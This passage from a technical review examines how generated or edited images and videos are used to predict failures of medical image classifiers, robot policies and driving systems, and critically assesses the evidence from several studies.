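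| | Tested classifier, real images | Tested classifier, edited images | Comparison classifier, real images | Comparison classifier, edited images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 99.1 | 5.5 | 74.4 | 76.0 |
| Pneumothorax | 93.3 | 17.9 | 93.7 | 81.7 |

If the edits had badly damaged the pictures, the comparison classifiers should have failed too. Unlike a reconstruction control, this check covers damage from the edit itself. It is not conclusive, because an artifact may cause errors in one network but not another. Also, the correct answer for every edited picture was "no", so a classifier that always answered "no" would have scored 100 percent.

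Most of the 2,774 edited COVID-19 pictures were probably made from X-rays used in training or validation, since the test set had only 384 positive X-rays. The tested classifier might have memorized those X-rays as positive. But the comparison classifier was trained on the same positive X-rays and still got 76 percent right, so memorization alone probably doesn't explain the 5.5 percent.

A population shift is a change in the patients themselves. The team added fluid in the lungs, pacemakers or consolidation (areas of lung filled with fluid or tissue) to X-rays of mostly healthy people, and tested models that outline the lungs. They scored the models with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the overlap between two areas divided by the sum of their sizes. Adding pacemakers lowered the score of a model trained on mostly healthy patients from 97.4 to 85.0 percent, and that of a comparison model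 trained on many abnormal X-rays from 95.5 to 87.3 percent.

The comparison model therefore lost 8.2 points, about two thirds of the other model's 12.4. Pacemakers may be difficult for both models, or the edits may have moved the edges of the lungs, so the original outlines no longer fit. The 4.2-point difference between the models is better evidence that the narrow training data caused a problem. The masks did help preserve the lungs. After the team added fluid, the comparison model's outlines scored 93.9 percent against the original labels when the edit used masks, and 80.1 percent when it used only a prompt.

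*RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) shows how often unwanted changes can occur without masks. A radiologist and a radiology resident reviewed 800 X-rays to which a generator had added a disease. They found an enlarged heart in 92 percent of the X-rays meant to show fluid in the lungs, where it is medically plausible, but also in 35 to 50 percent of the X-rays for each of the other diseases. Cooke and colleagues also found that adding one disease made diagnostic models more likely to report others, and took this as a sign of shortcuts. But models that reported an enlarged heart may often have been right, since many of the X-rays did show one.

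Pérez-García and colleagues acknowledge that a drop in performance on edited images does not necessarily predict a drop on real ones. They could have checked this for COVID-19, because they had real negative X-rays from the same source as the positive ones, but they used the negative ones only to develop the comparison classifier.

### Showing the same patient on another scanner

Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) directly compared generated changes with real ones in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*. A different scanner can alter the look of the whole image, so they couldn't limit the edit with a mask and used a deep structural causal model instead.

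A structural causal model describes each quantity as a function of its direct causes and of everything else that makes the case particular:

$$x=f(\text{pa},u).$$

Here $x$ is the X-ray, and $\text{pa}$ stands for the recorded causes of its appearance, which are the scanner and the patient's recorded sex. Everything else, such as the shape of the ribs, belongs to $u$. The model is "deep" because a neural network learns $f$. To show the same patient on another scanner, the program takes three steps:

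1. It infers $u$ from the X-ray, given the recorded scanner and sex.
2. It changes the scanner, for example from IDC to Philips.
3. It generates the X-ray again from the new scanner setting and the same $u$.

The network is a hierarchical variational autoencoder, which stores $u$ as a series of codes at different levels of detail. De Sousa Ribeiro, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models*, developed this version. For each pixel, their decoder predicts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. The program records how far the real pixel lies from the prediction, and applies the same deviation to the prediction for the new scanner:

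$$\epsilon=\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma},\qquad \tilde x=\tilde\mu+\tilde\sigma\,\epsilon.$$

Suppose the decoder predicts a brightness of 110 with a standard deviation of 5, and the real pixel is 120. Then $\epsilon$ is 2. If it predicts 130 with a standard deviation of 4 for the other scanner, the new pixel is $130+2\times4=138$, so a spot that was unusually bright for the old scanner stays unusually bright for the new one.

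When the scanner is unchanged, this formula returns the original pixel exactly, so a reconstruction control would show no loss even if the generator imitated the other scanner's images badly. Stammel and colleagues report no such control, but their comparison with real images is a more demanding test.

### The set-up of the comparison

The X-rays came from PadChest, a collection of more than 160,000 images, and the task was to detect pneumonia. Stammel and colleagues trained classifiers on only one group of images, such as those from Philips scanners, and measured how their performance changed on three kinds of test image:

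- real images from the other group, such as those from IDC scanners
- images from the training group's test set, regenerated as if they came from the other group
- the training group's test images with one of five classical changes: gamma correction (which mainly alters the mid-tones), contrast, brightness, sharpness or blur

They did this for scanner, recorded sex, and both together. For each shift they trained nine classifiers, three each of ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer. They chose real images that matched the training group in age and in the share of patients with pneumonia, so that differences in these would not affect the comparison.

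A second set of experiments used mammograms from EMBED, a dataset of more than 290,000 images. The classifiers assigned each mammogram to one of four categories of breast density. They were trained on images from one scanner, the Selenia Dimensions, and tested on images from three others.

### Direction, size and ranking

The generated images usually predicted whether performance would rise or fall. The predictions were correct for every classifier in the X-ray scanner tests and in the tests that changed both scanner and sex, in 83 percent of cases for recorded sex, and in 96 percent for mammograms. The scanner result is especially informative because performance fell when classifiers moved to Philips images but rose when they moved to IDC images. The generated images predicted the rise, but the classical changes did not.

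The team measured how well each method predicted the size of the change by averaging the difference between the predicted and real changes. The table shows this error in points on a 100-point scale. The performance metric for X-rays is average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks the images with pneumonia above the rest. For mammograms it is AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random image from a category above a random image from outside it, averaged over the four categories.

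| Real shift | Error of generated images | Smallest error of any classical change |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray: male patients | 1.3 | 1.8 (brightness) |
| X-ray: female patients | 1.1 | 1.7 (gamma) |
| X-ray: Philips scanner | 1.7 | 4.1 (sharpness) |
| X-ray: IDC scanner | 3.2 | 3.1 (blur) |
| X-ray: male patients, Philips | 0.3 | 1.6 (blur) |
| X-ray: female patients, Philips | 0.8 | 1.1 (brightness) |
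| X-ray: male patients, IDC | 0.9 | 1.3 (brightness) |
| X-ray: female patients, IDC | 3.2 | 8.3 (sharpness) |
| Mammogram: Senograph 2000D | 3.1 | 3.3 (gamma) |
| Mammogram: Lorad Selenia | 0.7 | 0.4 (three changes tied) |
| Mammogram: Clearview CSm | 0.3 | 1.3 (gamma) |

The generated images had the smaller error for 9 of the 11 shifts. The last column makes the classical changes look better than they would in practice, because it shows the best of five for each shift, chosen after the real result was known. A tester would have to choose one in advance, and no single change was best for every shift.

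The generated images poorly predicted the drop in performance for the Senograph 2000D. The classical changes barely affected performance on mammograms, so their errors of about 4 points for this scanner are probably close to the real drop. If so, the generated images, which were off by 3.1 points, reproduced only about a quarter of it. Predictions for female patients had a small average error but were inconsistent in direction. The real changes for recorded sex were smaller and more variable than those for scanners, so a small error could reverse the predicted direction.

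For ranking, the team used Kendall's $\tau$. It takes every pair of results and checks whether the generated and real images put the two in the same order:

$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs in the same order}-\text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

A value of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no relation. The next table also gives the ordinary correlation $r$ between predicted and real changes. The paper describes the classical changes as weaker on mammograms but gives no figures for them in the text.

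| | $r$, generated | $r$, best classical | $\tau$, generated | $\tau$, best classical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray scanner | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| Recorded sex | 0.85 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| Scanner and sex | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.83 | 0.43 |
| Mammogram scanner | 0.69 | – | 0.53 | – |

These figures pool several shifts, so they do not show directly whether the method can rank classifiers facing the same new scanner. The X-ray scanner test has 18 results, nine for each direction, which make 153 pairs. In 81 of those pairs, one classifier moved to Philips and the other to IDC. If performance fell every time on Philips and rose every time on IDC, as the averages suggest, a method that predicted only the direction of each change correctly would order all 81 pairs correctly. If it ordered half of the other 72 pairs correctly, $\tau$ would be $81/153=0.53$, slightly above the reported 0.49.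 The scanner result is therefore no evidence that a hospital can use generated images to predict which of nine classifiers will lose the most performance on its scanner.

The other X-ray results are more encouraging. By the same calculation, the order of the shifts alone could produce a $\tau$ of at most 0.53 for recorded sex, where the reported value is 0.70, and at most 0.77 for the combined changes, where it is 0.83. The generated images must therefore have ranked classifiers within a shift better than chance. For mammograms the limit is 0.69, above the reported 0.53, so that result doesn't show whether the generated images did the same.

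Another weakness of the correlations is that the predicted and real changes both start from the same classifier's score on its own test set, so a chance error in that score moves both in the same direction. This should also raise the correlation for the classical changes, so it does not explain why the generated images did so much better.

A more important difference is that the generator was trained on images from the target scanners, though not on the test patients or the diagnostic labels. The classical changes used no information about those scanners, and each had one fixed strength. The study therefore can't separate the effect of using semantic rather than classical changes from the effect of having information about the target scanners. A fairer classical baseline would adjust the brightness and contrast of the test images to match a sample from the target scanner.

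### What the causal graph contributes

A causal graph shows which quantities affect which others. In Stammel and colleagues' graph for X-rays, scanner and recorded sex each affect the image but not each other, so when the program changes the scanner, it does not change the recorded sex. Because the graph has so few arrows, a generator that took scanner and sex as settings would do the same.

A graph matters more when one recorded attribute affects another. In *To do(x) or not to do(x)*, Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas (2026) studied generated X-rays as training data. In their graph, age affects the chance of fluid around the lungs, and both affect lung size. They compared a causal generator with one that used the same associations in both directions. When they added or removed fluid, the apparent age differed from the patient's real age by an average of 9.7 years with the two-way generator and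 3.8 years with the causal one. A third generator, which kept all other attributes fixed, did as well as the causal one on this test. But it did worse when they changed the patient's age, because it did not adjust the fluid and lung size to match.

The causal graph also has to be right. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this on coloured digits, where they knew the true causes because they had generated the data. When they reversed the graph's arrows, the causal generator did as badly as the worse of the other two generators in each comparison.

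A hidden common cause can also make a simple graph wrong. If a hospital uses its Philips scanner mainly for very ill patients, the generator may learn signs of illness as part of the "Philips" look. In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) note that researchers cannot test for such hidden causes directly from observational data. Stammel and colleagues caution that changing the recorded sex may also change other features associated with it.

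The generator may also change attributes that should be preserved according to the graph. Xing and colleagues changed the apparent sex in X-rays, then used a separate classifier to check whether the presence or absence of fluid around the lungs had been preserved. The classifier recognised the original status in 66.5 percent of images from a hierarchical autoencoder, the type of generator used in the May study, and in 81 to 89 percent of images from three other generators. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) describes a related problem in diffusion models, where guidance can strengthen every attribute at once.

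Editing an image to change the scanner or the patient's sex could also remove signs of pneumonia, and the May study did not have radiologists check that the labels were still correct.

### Is the generator or the classifier at fault?

In *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) object to using one opaque model to explain another. When a classifier's output changes on a generated image, the cause may be a weakness in the classifier, an artifact, or the generator's image prior, which is what it has learned about how images look.

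Their alternative uses no generator. For a scan classified as healthy, the program finds a similar scan classified as diseased and identifies a small set of its pixels that is enough to produce that classification. It then moves the values in a small patch of the healthy scan towards the values of those pixels until the classification changes. On brain scans, this succeeded 85 percent of the time within a fairly small distance from the original. A GAN usually changed the classification too, but its images were much further from the originals and unusually similar to one another. Kelly and colleagues take this as evidence that the GAN had learned to apply one simple change to every scan.

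This method can show that a small patch is enough to change a diagnosis, but it does not simulate a new scanner. Without a generator, a tester would need another way to make realistic changes to the whole image. The objection still applies to the May study, where a classifier might do worse on the regenerated X-rays simply because they look generated.

The agreement with real scanners is good evidence against this objection, because artifacts alone would be unlikely to raise performance for IDC, lower it for Philips, and come within two points of the real change for eight of the eleven shifts. But the agreement is between averages. A classifier could lose the same amount of performance on real and generated images while failing on different patients for different reasons, so the generator could still have caused any single failure on a generated image.

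Researchers can also check a generator by using it on classifiers trained to have a known flaw. Xing and colleagues trained ten classifiers to detect fluid around the lungs, using data in which the fluid was linked increasingly strongly to the direction from which the X-ray was taken. They then used a generator to change the apparent direction. This changed 11 percent of the answers when there was no built-in link and 47 percent when the link was strongest. The generator therefore revealed the known flaw, although its own errors may account for some of the 11 percent. This check needs no real images from a new setting, but it covers only the flaws that researchers think to build in.

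Comparing performance on real and generated images requires labelled real images of the same shift, and a hospital that has those can test its classifier on them directly. Generated tests would be more useful where such labels do not exist, but there the hospital has to assume that the agreement found elsewhere still holds. The May study supports this assumption most strongly for a scanner that has already produced many images, even if nobody has labelled them for the disease. The generator can learn what that scanner's images look like, and the errors of 0.3 to 3.2 points in the table roughly indicate how far off the prediction might be. If the training data include no images from a scanner, the generator cannot learn what its images look like, and the study provides no estimate of the error.

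## Robots: checking predicted failures with physical trials

A robot laboratory can often physically recreate an edit, for example by changing a lamp or laying a blue cloth on the table, and then count how often the robot fails. A hospital that compares generated X-rays with real ones has to rely on existing images.

The model under test is a policy, a program that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Its usual score is the success rate, the share of attempts in which the robot completes its task.

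### RoboART's edited camera images

In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tried to predict a policy's success rate in changed conditions without running the robot in them. (Red teaming means deliberately searching for a system's failures.) Their method, RoboART, edits images from the robot's cameras and measures how much the edited images differ from the policy's training images.

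The robot, an arm with a gripper, had to pick up an object its operator chose. One camera pointed down at the table and another was mounted on the robot's wrist. The policies were trained on more than 3,000 grasps, all recorded under the same lighting and on the same pink mat.

For each condition, the team had Imagen 3, Google's image generator, edit images from the start of held-out grasps according to a written instruction, such as adding a person near the table. Imagen made four versions of each image. A vision-language model, Gemini Pro 1.5, then picked the best version or rejected all four. The team gave Gemini a shortened version of the instruction, because the full one could lead it to reject many acceptable edits. The process produced 100 edited images per condition. The paper doesn't report what share of images Gemini rejected, or any check of its choices against human judgement.

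The edits had visible faults. Coloured light did not change the objects' shadows as a real lamp would. Imagen also edited the two cameras' images separately, so an added object could have a different shape in each. The team imitated a change in the table's height by having Imagen recolour the mat and then zooming in on the table. Changing the mat's colour alone also made the robot less successful, so the new colour is a confound if the table in the physical trials kept its pink mat.

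### From unusual images to a predicted success rate

A policy converts what the cameras record into a list of numbers, $\phi(o)$, before it chooses a movement. RoboART compares this list for an edited image $o$ with the lists for ordinary training images. It finds the $k$ most similar ones and averages their distances:

$$s(o)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(1-\cos(\phi(o),\phi(o_i))\big).$$

An image counts as an anomaly if its score exceeds a threshold $\tau$. The predicted success rate for condition $f$ is $1-\alpha_f$, where $\alpha_f$ is the share of anomalies among the edited images for that condition.

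RoboART sets the threshold so that its predicted success rate roughly matches the measured rate in ordinary conditions. Both policies succeeded in about 65 percent of 30 ordinary trials, so about 35 percent of ordinary images should count as anomalies. With $n$ held-out images and a success rate $R$, the threshold is the $\lceil (n+1)R\rceil$-th lowest score. With 70 images, $71\times0.65=46.15$, so the threshold is the 47th lowest score and the 23 images above it count as anomalies. If 55 of 100 edited images with blue light score above the threshold, RoboART predicts a success rate of 45 percent.

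This procedure matches only the totals, so the robot may succeed from some of the 23 unusual starting images and fail from some of the other 47. An image can be unusual in a harmless way, and a change that the cameras do not record, such as a heavier object, does not affect the score. Only physical trials can show whether the score predicts failures well enough to be useful.

### Twelve conditions and more than 500 trials

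Majumdar and colleagues tested two policies. The plain diffusion policy generates a short series of movements by removing noise, much as a diffusion model generates an image. The hybrid policy can also choose a point for the arm to reach and have a conventional planning program compute the route.

The twelve conditions were red, green and blue light; red, green and blue table surfaces; four added objects (two trash cans, a laptop and a candle); a person close to the table; and a different table height. The team ran each policy at least 20 times in each condition.

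RoboART correctly predicted that added objects and people would do the hybrid policy little harm, changes in light and table surface moderate harm, and a change in table height the most harm. Changing the height by a few centimetres cut the success rate from about 65 to 10 percent, while a person standing nearby made almost no difference. RoboART also correctly predicted that blue light and a new table height would hurt the plain diffusion policy more than the hybrid one.

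The table compares these predictions with a second set, based on anomaly scores from real images of the changed scenes instead of edited ones. The rank correlation is 1 when the predicted and measured orders are identical. The error is the average difference between predicted and measured success rates, in percentage points.

| | Hybrid policy | Diffusion policy |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation, edited images | 0.8 | 0.7 |
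| Average error, edited images | 10 | 19 |
| Rank correlation, real images | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Average error, real images | 20 | 21 |

The predicted order was good but not exact. Spearman's rank correlation is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d$ is the difference between a condition's predicted and measured rank. For twelve conditions, a correlation of 0.8 means that a typical condition was about two places out.

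The predicted success rates are less convincing. The team describes errors of up to 19 points as roughly what chance would produce with about 20 trials. But chance in the trials and in the sample of edited images should produce an average error of at most about 10 points, which can explain the hybrid policy's result but not the diffusion policy's. Even a 10-point average error is not clearly good, because always guessing the midpoint would give an average error of about 14 points if the true rates were spread evenly between 10 and 65 percent.

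The predictions also depend on $k$ and on the number of ordinary images used for comparison. Across the combinations the team tried, the hybrid policy's rank correlation ranged from 0.49 to 0.79, and the main result uses one of the best. A tester without results from physical trials could not tell which combination to use.

Real images gave larger average prediction errors than edited images for both policies, which suggests that bad edits were not the main problem. The comparison is noisy because the team had only about 20 real images per condition. For the diffusion policy, the original threshold also flagged most of the real images, so the team reset it as if the policy succeeded 80 percent of the time in ordinary conditions instead of 65. Even then, the error was 21 points. Much of the error probably comes from treating unusual images as failures, which better image editing would not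 fix.

### Training on the predicted weak conditions

RoboART predicted that blue light, a blue table surface and a changed table height would hurt the hybrid policy most. The team spent an hour on each condition, recording about 100 new grasps. They then trained the policy further on a mixture of 80 percent old and 20 percent new data.

In physical trials, the success rate in the three conditions rose by a factor of two to seven. It also rose in ordinary conditions, and by a factor of two to five under the other colours of light and table surface, although the team had recorded no new data for those colours.

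This shows that the new recordings helped, but not that RoboART chose the best conditions to record. The gains in other conditions suggest that a policy trained on one pink mat might benefit from almost any added variety. A fair comparison would require training a second policy on 300 new grasps from conditions picked at random.

### Why the first image is not enough

RoboART scores only the image from the start of each attempt, but the policy then makes up to 30 decisions, each covering about a second of movement. Its movements determine what the cameras record next. If blue light makes the gripper stop a centimetre to the left of a block, the next image shows the gripper in an unfamiliar position, and the starting image doesn't show whether the policy will then correct its error or make a larger one.

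Small differences in reliability also accumulate over a task. If a robot makes 30 decisions, each with a 2 percent chance of an error it cannot recover from, its success rate is $0.98^{30}$, or 55 percent. If a change of lighting raises that chance to 4 percent, the success rate falls to 29 percent.

A closed-loop test includes these effects by letting the policy's movements determine the next image. One way to do this is with a video model that takes the current image $o_t$ and the planned movement $a_t$ and generates the next image:

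$$a_t=\pi(o_t,\ell),\qquad o_{t+1}\sim M(o_t,a_t),$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\ell$ the instruction and $M$ the video model. The policy receives the generated image, plans another movement, and the loop continues until the attempt ends. Conventional physics simulators can do the same, but someone has to rebuild each scene in them and tune its lighting and materials, as *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) explains, and they handle soft objects poorly.

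### Gemini robots in a video made by Veo

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a version of the video model Veo 2 that was further trained on recordings of robots so that it could generate video to match a given series of robot poses. The model generates the views from the robot's four cameras as one tiled picture, which helps keep them consistent.

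They first tested eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot in ordinary scenes. The tests covered five tasks, such as putting grapes into one compartment of a box, in 80 combinations of scene and instruction. People marked each eight-second video as a success or a failure, and the team ran the same combinations on real robots. The success rates predicted from the videos ranked the policies accurately and had a strong linear correlation with the real rates, but they were too low.

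The team then used an image editor to alter the overhead view of each scene, and another version of Veo 2 to generate the other three views to match. The changes were a coloured cloth, a small soft toy, a large soft toy, and an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle. The team rebuilt the edited scenes as closely as it could with real cloths, toys and objects, and ran the robots in them too. The whole study included more than 1,600 physical trials.

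For the strongest policy, the videos correctly predicted that the toys would matter least, the cloth more and the unfamiliar object most. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86. But if it was calculated from only four data points, one for each kind of change, unrelated numbers would produce a correlation at least that high about one time in 14.

The team also reported a mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) of 0.06. For each condition, the violation is the largest difference in real success rate between it and any condition that the predictions rank on the wrong side of it. The MMRV is the average of these violations. Suppose the real success rates are 60, 50 and 20 percent and the predictions are 40, 45 and 10. The first two are in the wrong order and their real success rates differ by 0.10, so the MMRV is $(0.10+0.10+0)/3\approx0.07$. A low value means that the predicted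 order is wrong only for conditions with similar real success rates.

Unlike an anomaly score, the videos can also offer clues about why a policy fails. In one edited scene, the robot was told to put a pink brush in a bowl but reached for a familiar banana. In another, the robot closed a laptop with a pair of scissors still on it. When the team recreated some of the dangerous scenes with props, the real robot behaved in the same unsafe way.

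The video model still had difficulty simulating contact with small objects. In one video, a new object appeared while the gripper was handling another. Choromanski and colleagues also tested nothing longer than eight seconds, and errors in generated video tend to accumulate over time.

### Videos that invent successes

Video models released in 2026 often rank policies in nearly the same order as real trials do. *RoboWorld* (2026) ran eight policies inside generated video and compared the results with RoboArena, a public ranking based on real robots. The correlation was 0.989, and the whole test took 100 hours on an H100 graphics processor. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 for six policies, each tested on the same 90 sessions.

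The second result comes from an easier test. The video model received the policy's complete series of movements and only had to show their outcome. The policy never had to react to a generated image, so the test doesn't show how it would respond to a faulty one. *Pelican-Sim 1.0* (2026) uses the same procedure with a physics simulator in place of real robots, and states that this isn't a closed-loop test.

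A high correlation can also hide large errors. *PrimeSim* (2026) reports that an existing video model had a correlation of 0.91 with a physics simulator, yet underestimated the three best policies by 12 to 18 points. A developer choosing between good policies would need accurate estimates for those policies in particular. The paper's own model had an average error of 2.8 points.

Other video models make tasks look easier than they are. Both models in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) did this, though the real success rates came from only five attempts per task and policy. In *DreamTrue* (2026), the ordinary video models sometimes showed a completed task after the gripper had missed the object. According to a line fitted to their results, a policy that succeeds 10 percent of the time in a physics simulator would appear to succeed about 18 percent of the time in the video. *ProWorld* (2026)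 reduces these false successes by adding failed attempts to the video model's training data.

An invented success corresponds to an out-of-class image, and it can be hard to filter out because the video may look realistic. A video model that works for one group of policies also may not work for the next. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a new policy may reach situations that the model handles badly, or benefit from one of the model's faults.

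### Generated scenery in a driving simulator

Driving tests can avoid invented physics by using a generative model only for the camera image. In *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*, Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024) left the car's motion to a conventional simulator. At each step, a generative model alters the simulator's image to show, for example, a desert or a dust storm. The driving system steers using the altered image, and the simulator moves the car accordingly. OmniDreams, a newer system, works similarly inside the AlpaSim simulator, which handles traffic and physics.

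Baresi and colleagues compared three ways of repainting. Instruction editing changes the whole image to follow an instruction such as "change season to autumn". Inpainting replaces everything except the road, whose exact pixels the simulator provides. The third method adds a refinement step that blends the road into its new surroundings, using the edges in the original image as a guide.

An automatic validator then outlined the road in the original and repainted images and rejected the repainted image if the outlines scored below 0.9 for similarity on a scale from 0 to 1. It rejected 48 percent of the images from instruction editing, under 1 percent from inpainting, and 12 percent from inpainting with refinement.

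The team showed people 108 pairs of images, half of which the validator had accepted, and asked whether both images in each pair showed the same road. The people agreed on 87 pairs. Of the 23 pairs they judged to show different roads, the validator had wrongly accepted 3, or 13 percent. The paper reports this error as 3 percent, which is 3 out of all 87 pairs. The validator had also rejected 16 of the 64 pairs that people judged to show the same road, or 25 percent.

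The diffusion models took between 0.9 and 2.2 seconds per image, and their successive images could differ too much for a continuous drive. The team therefore trained a faster network, CycleGAN, to imitate each combination of method and condition. It took 12 milliseconds per image and lengthened a test run by 2 percent. The people who checked the roads judged the diffusion models' images, not the CycleGAN images that the driving systems received.

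Each of four lane-keeping systems drove in nine conditions with each of the three methods, for 108 runs in all. The team sorted the conditions by distance from the training images: familiar (sunny, summer and afternoon), in between (autumn, desert and winter), and unfamiliar (dust storm, forest and night). The table shows the number of collisions and lane departures.

| | Familiar | In between | Unfamiliar | Total |
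|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction editing | 35 | 124 | 252 | 411 |
| Inpainting | 12 | 24 | 61 | 97 |
| Inpainting with refinement | 22 | 20 | 50 | 92 |

The 600 failures are about 20 times the 31 that the team found using the simulator's own weather and lighting. But 411 of the 600 came from instruction editing, whose pictures people rated as the least realistic. The team acknowledges that the poor realism may itself have misled the driving systems. Under the same conditions, each of the other methods produced less than a quarter as many failures, so dust or darkness alone cannot explain most of the 411.

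The study has no reconstruction control. The closest substitute is the familiar conditions, since making a scene sunny should add little difficulty for a system trained in similar light. The generator itself may have caused some of the 69 failures in those conditions.

The team did not test a real car in these conditions, but a retraining experiment gives some indirect evidence that the generated images were useful. After further training on both original and generated images, the driving systems had 35 percent fewer failures on average in the simulator's own conditions, and up to 82 percent fewer in fog. The team did not compare this with the same amount of further training on the original images alone, so some of the gain could come from the extra training.

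The team also tried its method in CARLA, a more detailed simulator with city traffic, on a driving system called InterFuser. With the ordinary images, the system had no traffic violations or collisions in ten scenarios. With the generated ones, it ran 25 red lights and hit three vehicles. This time the validator also checked the outlines of traffic lights, vehicles, signs and pedestrians, but outlines do not show colour. If CycleGAN turned a red light grey or green, the image would still pass, and the car would be marked as running a light that no longer looked red. Checking the images from those 25 incidents would show how often that happened.
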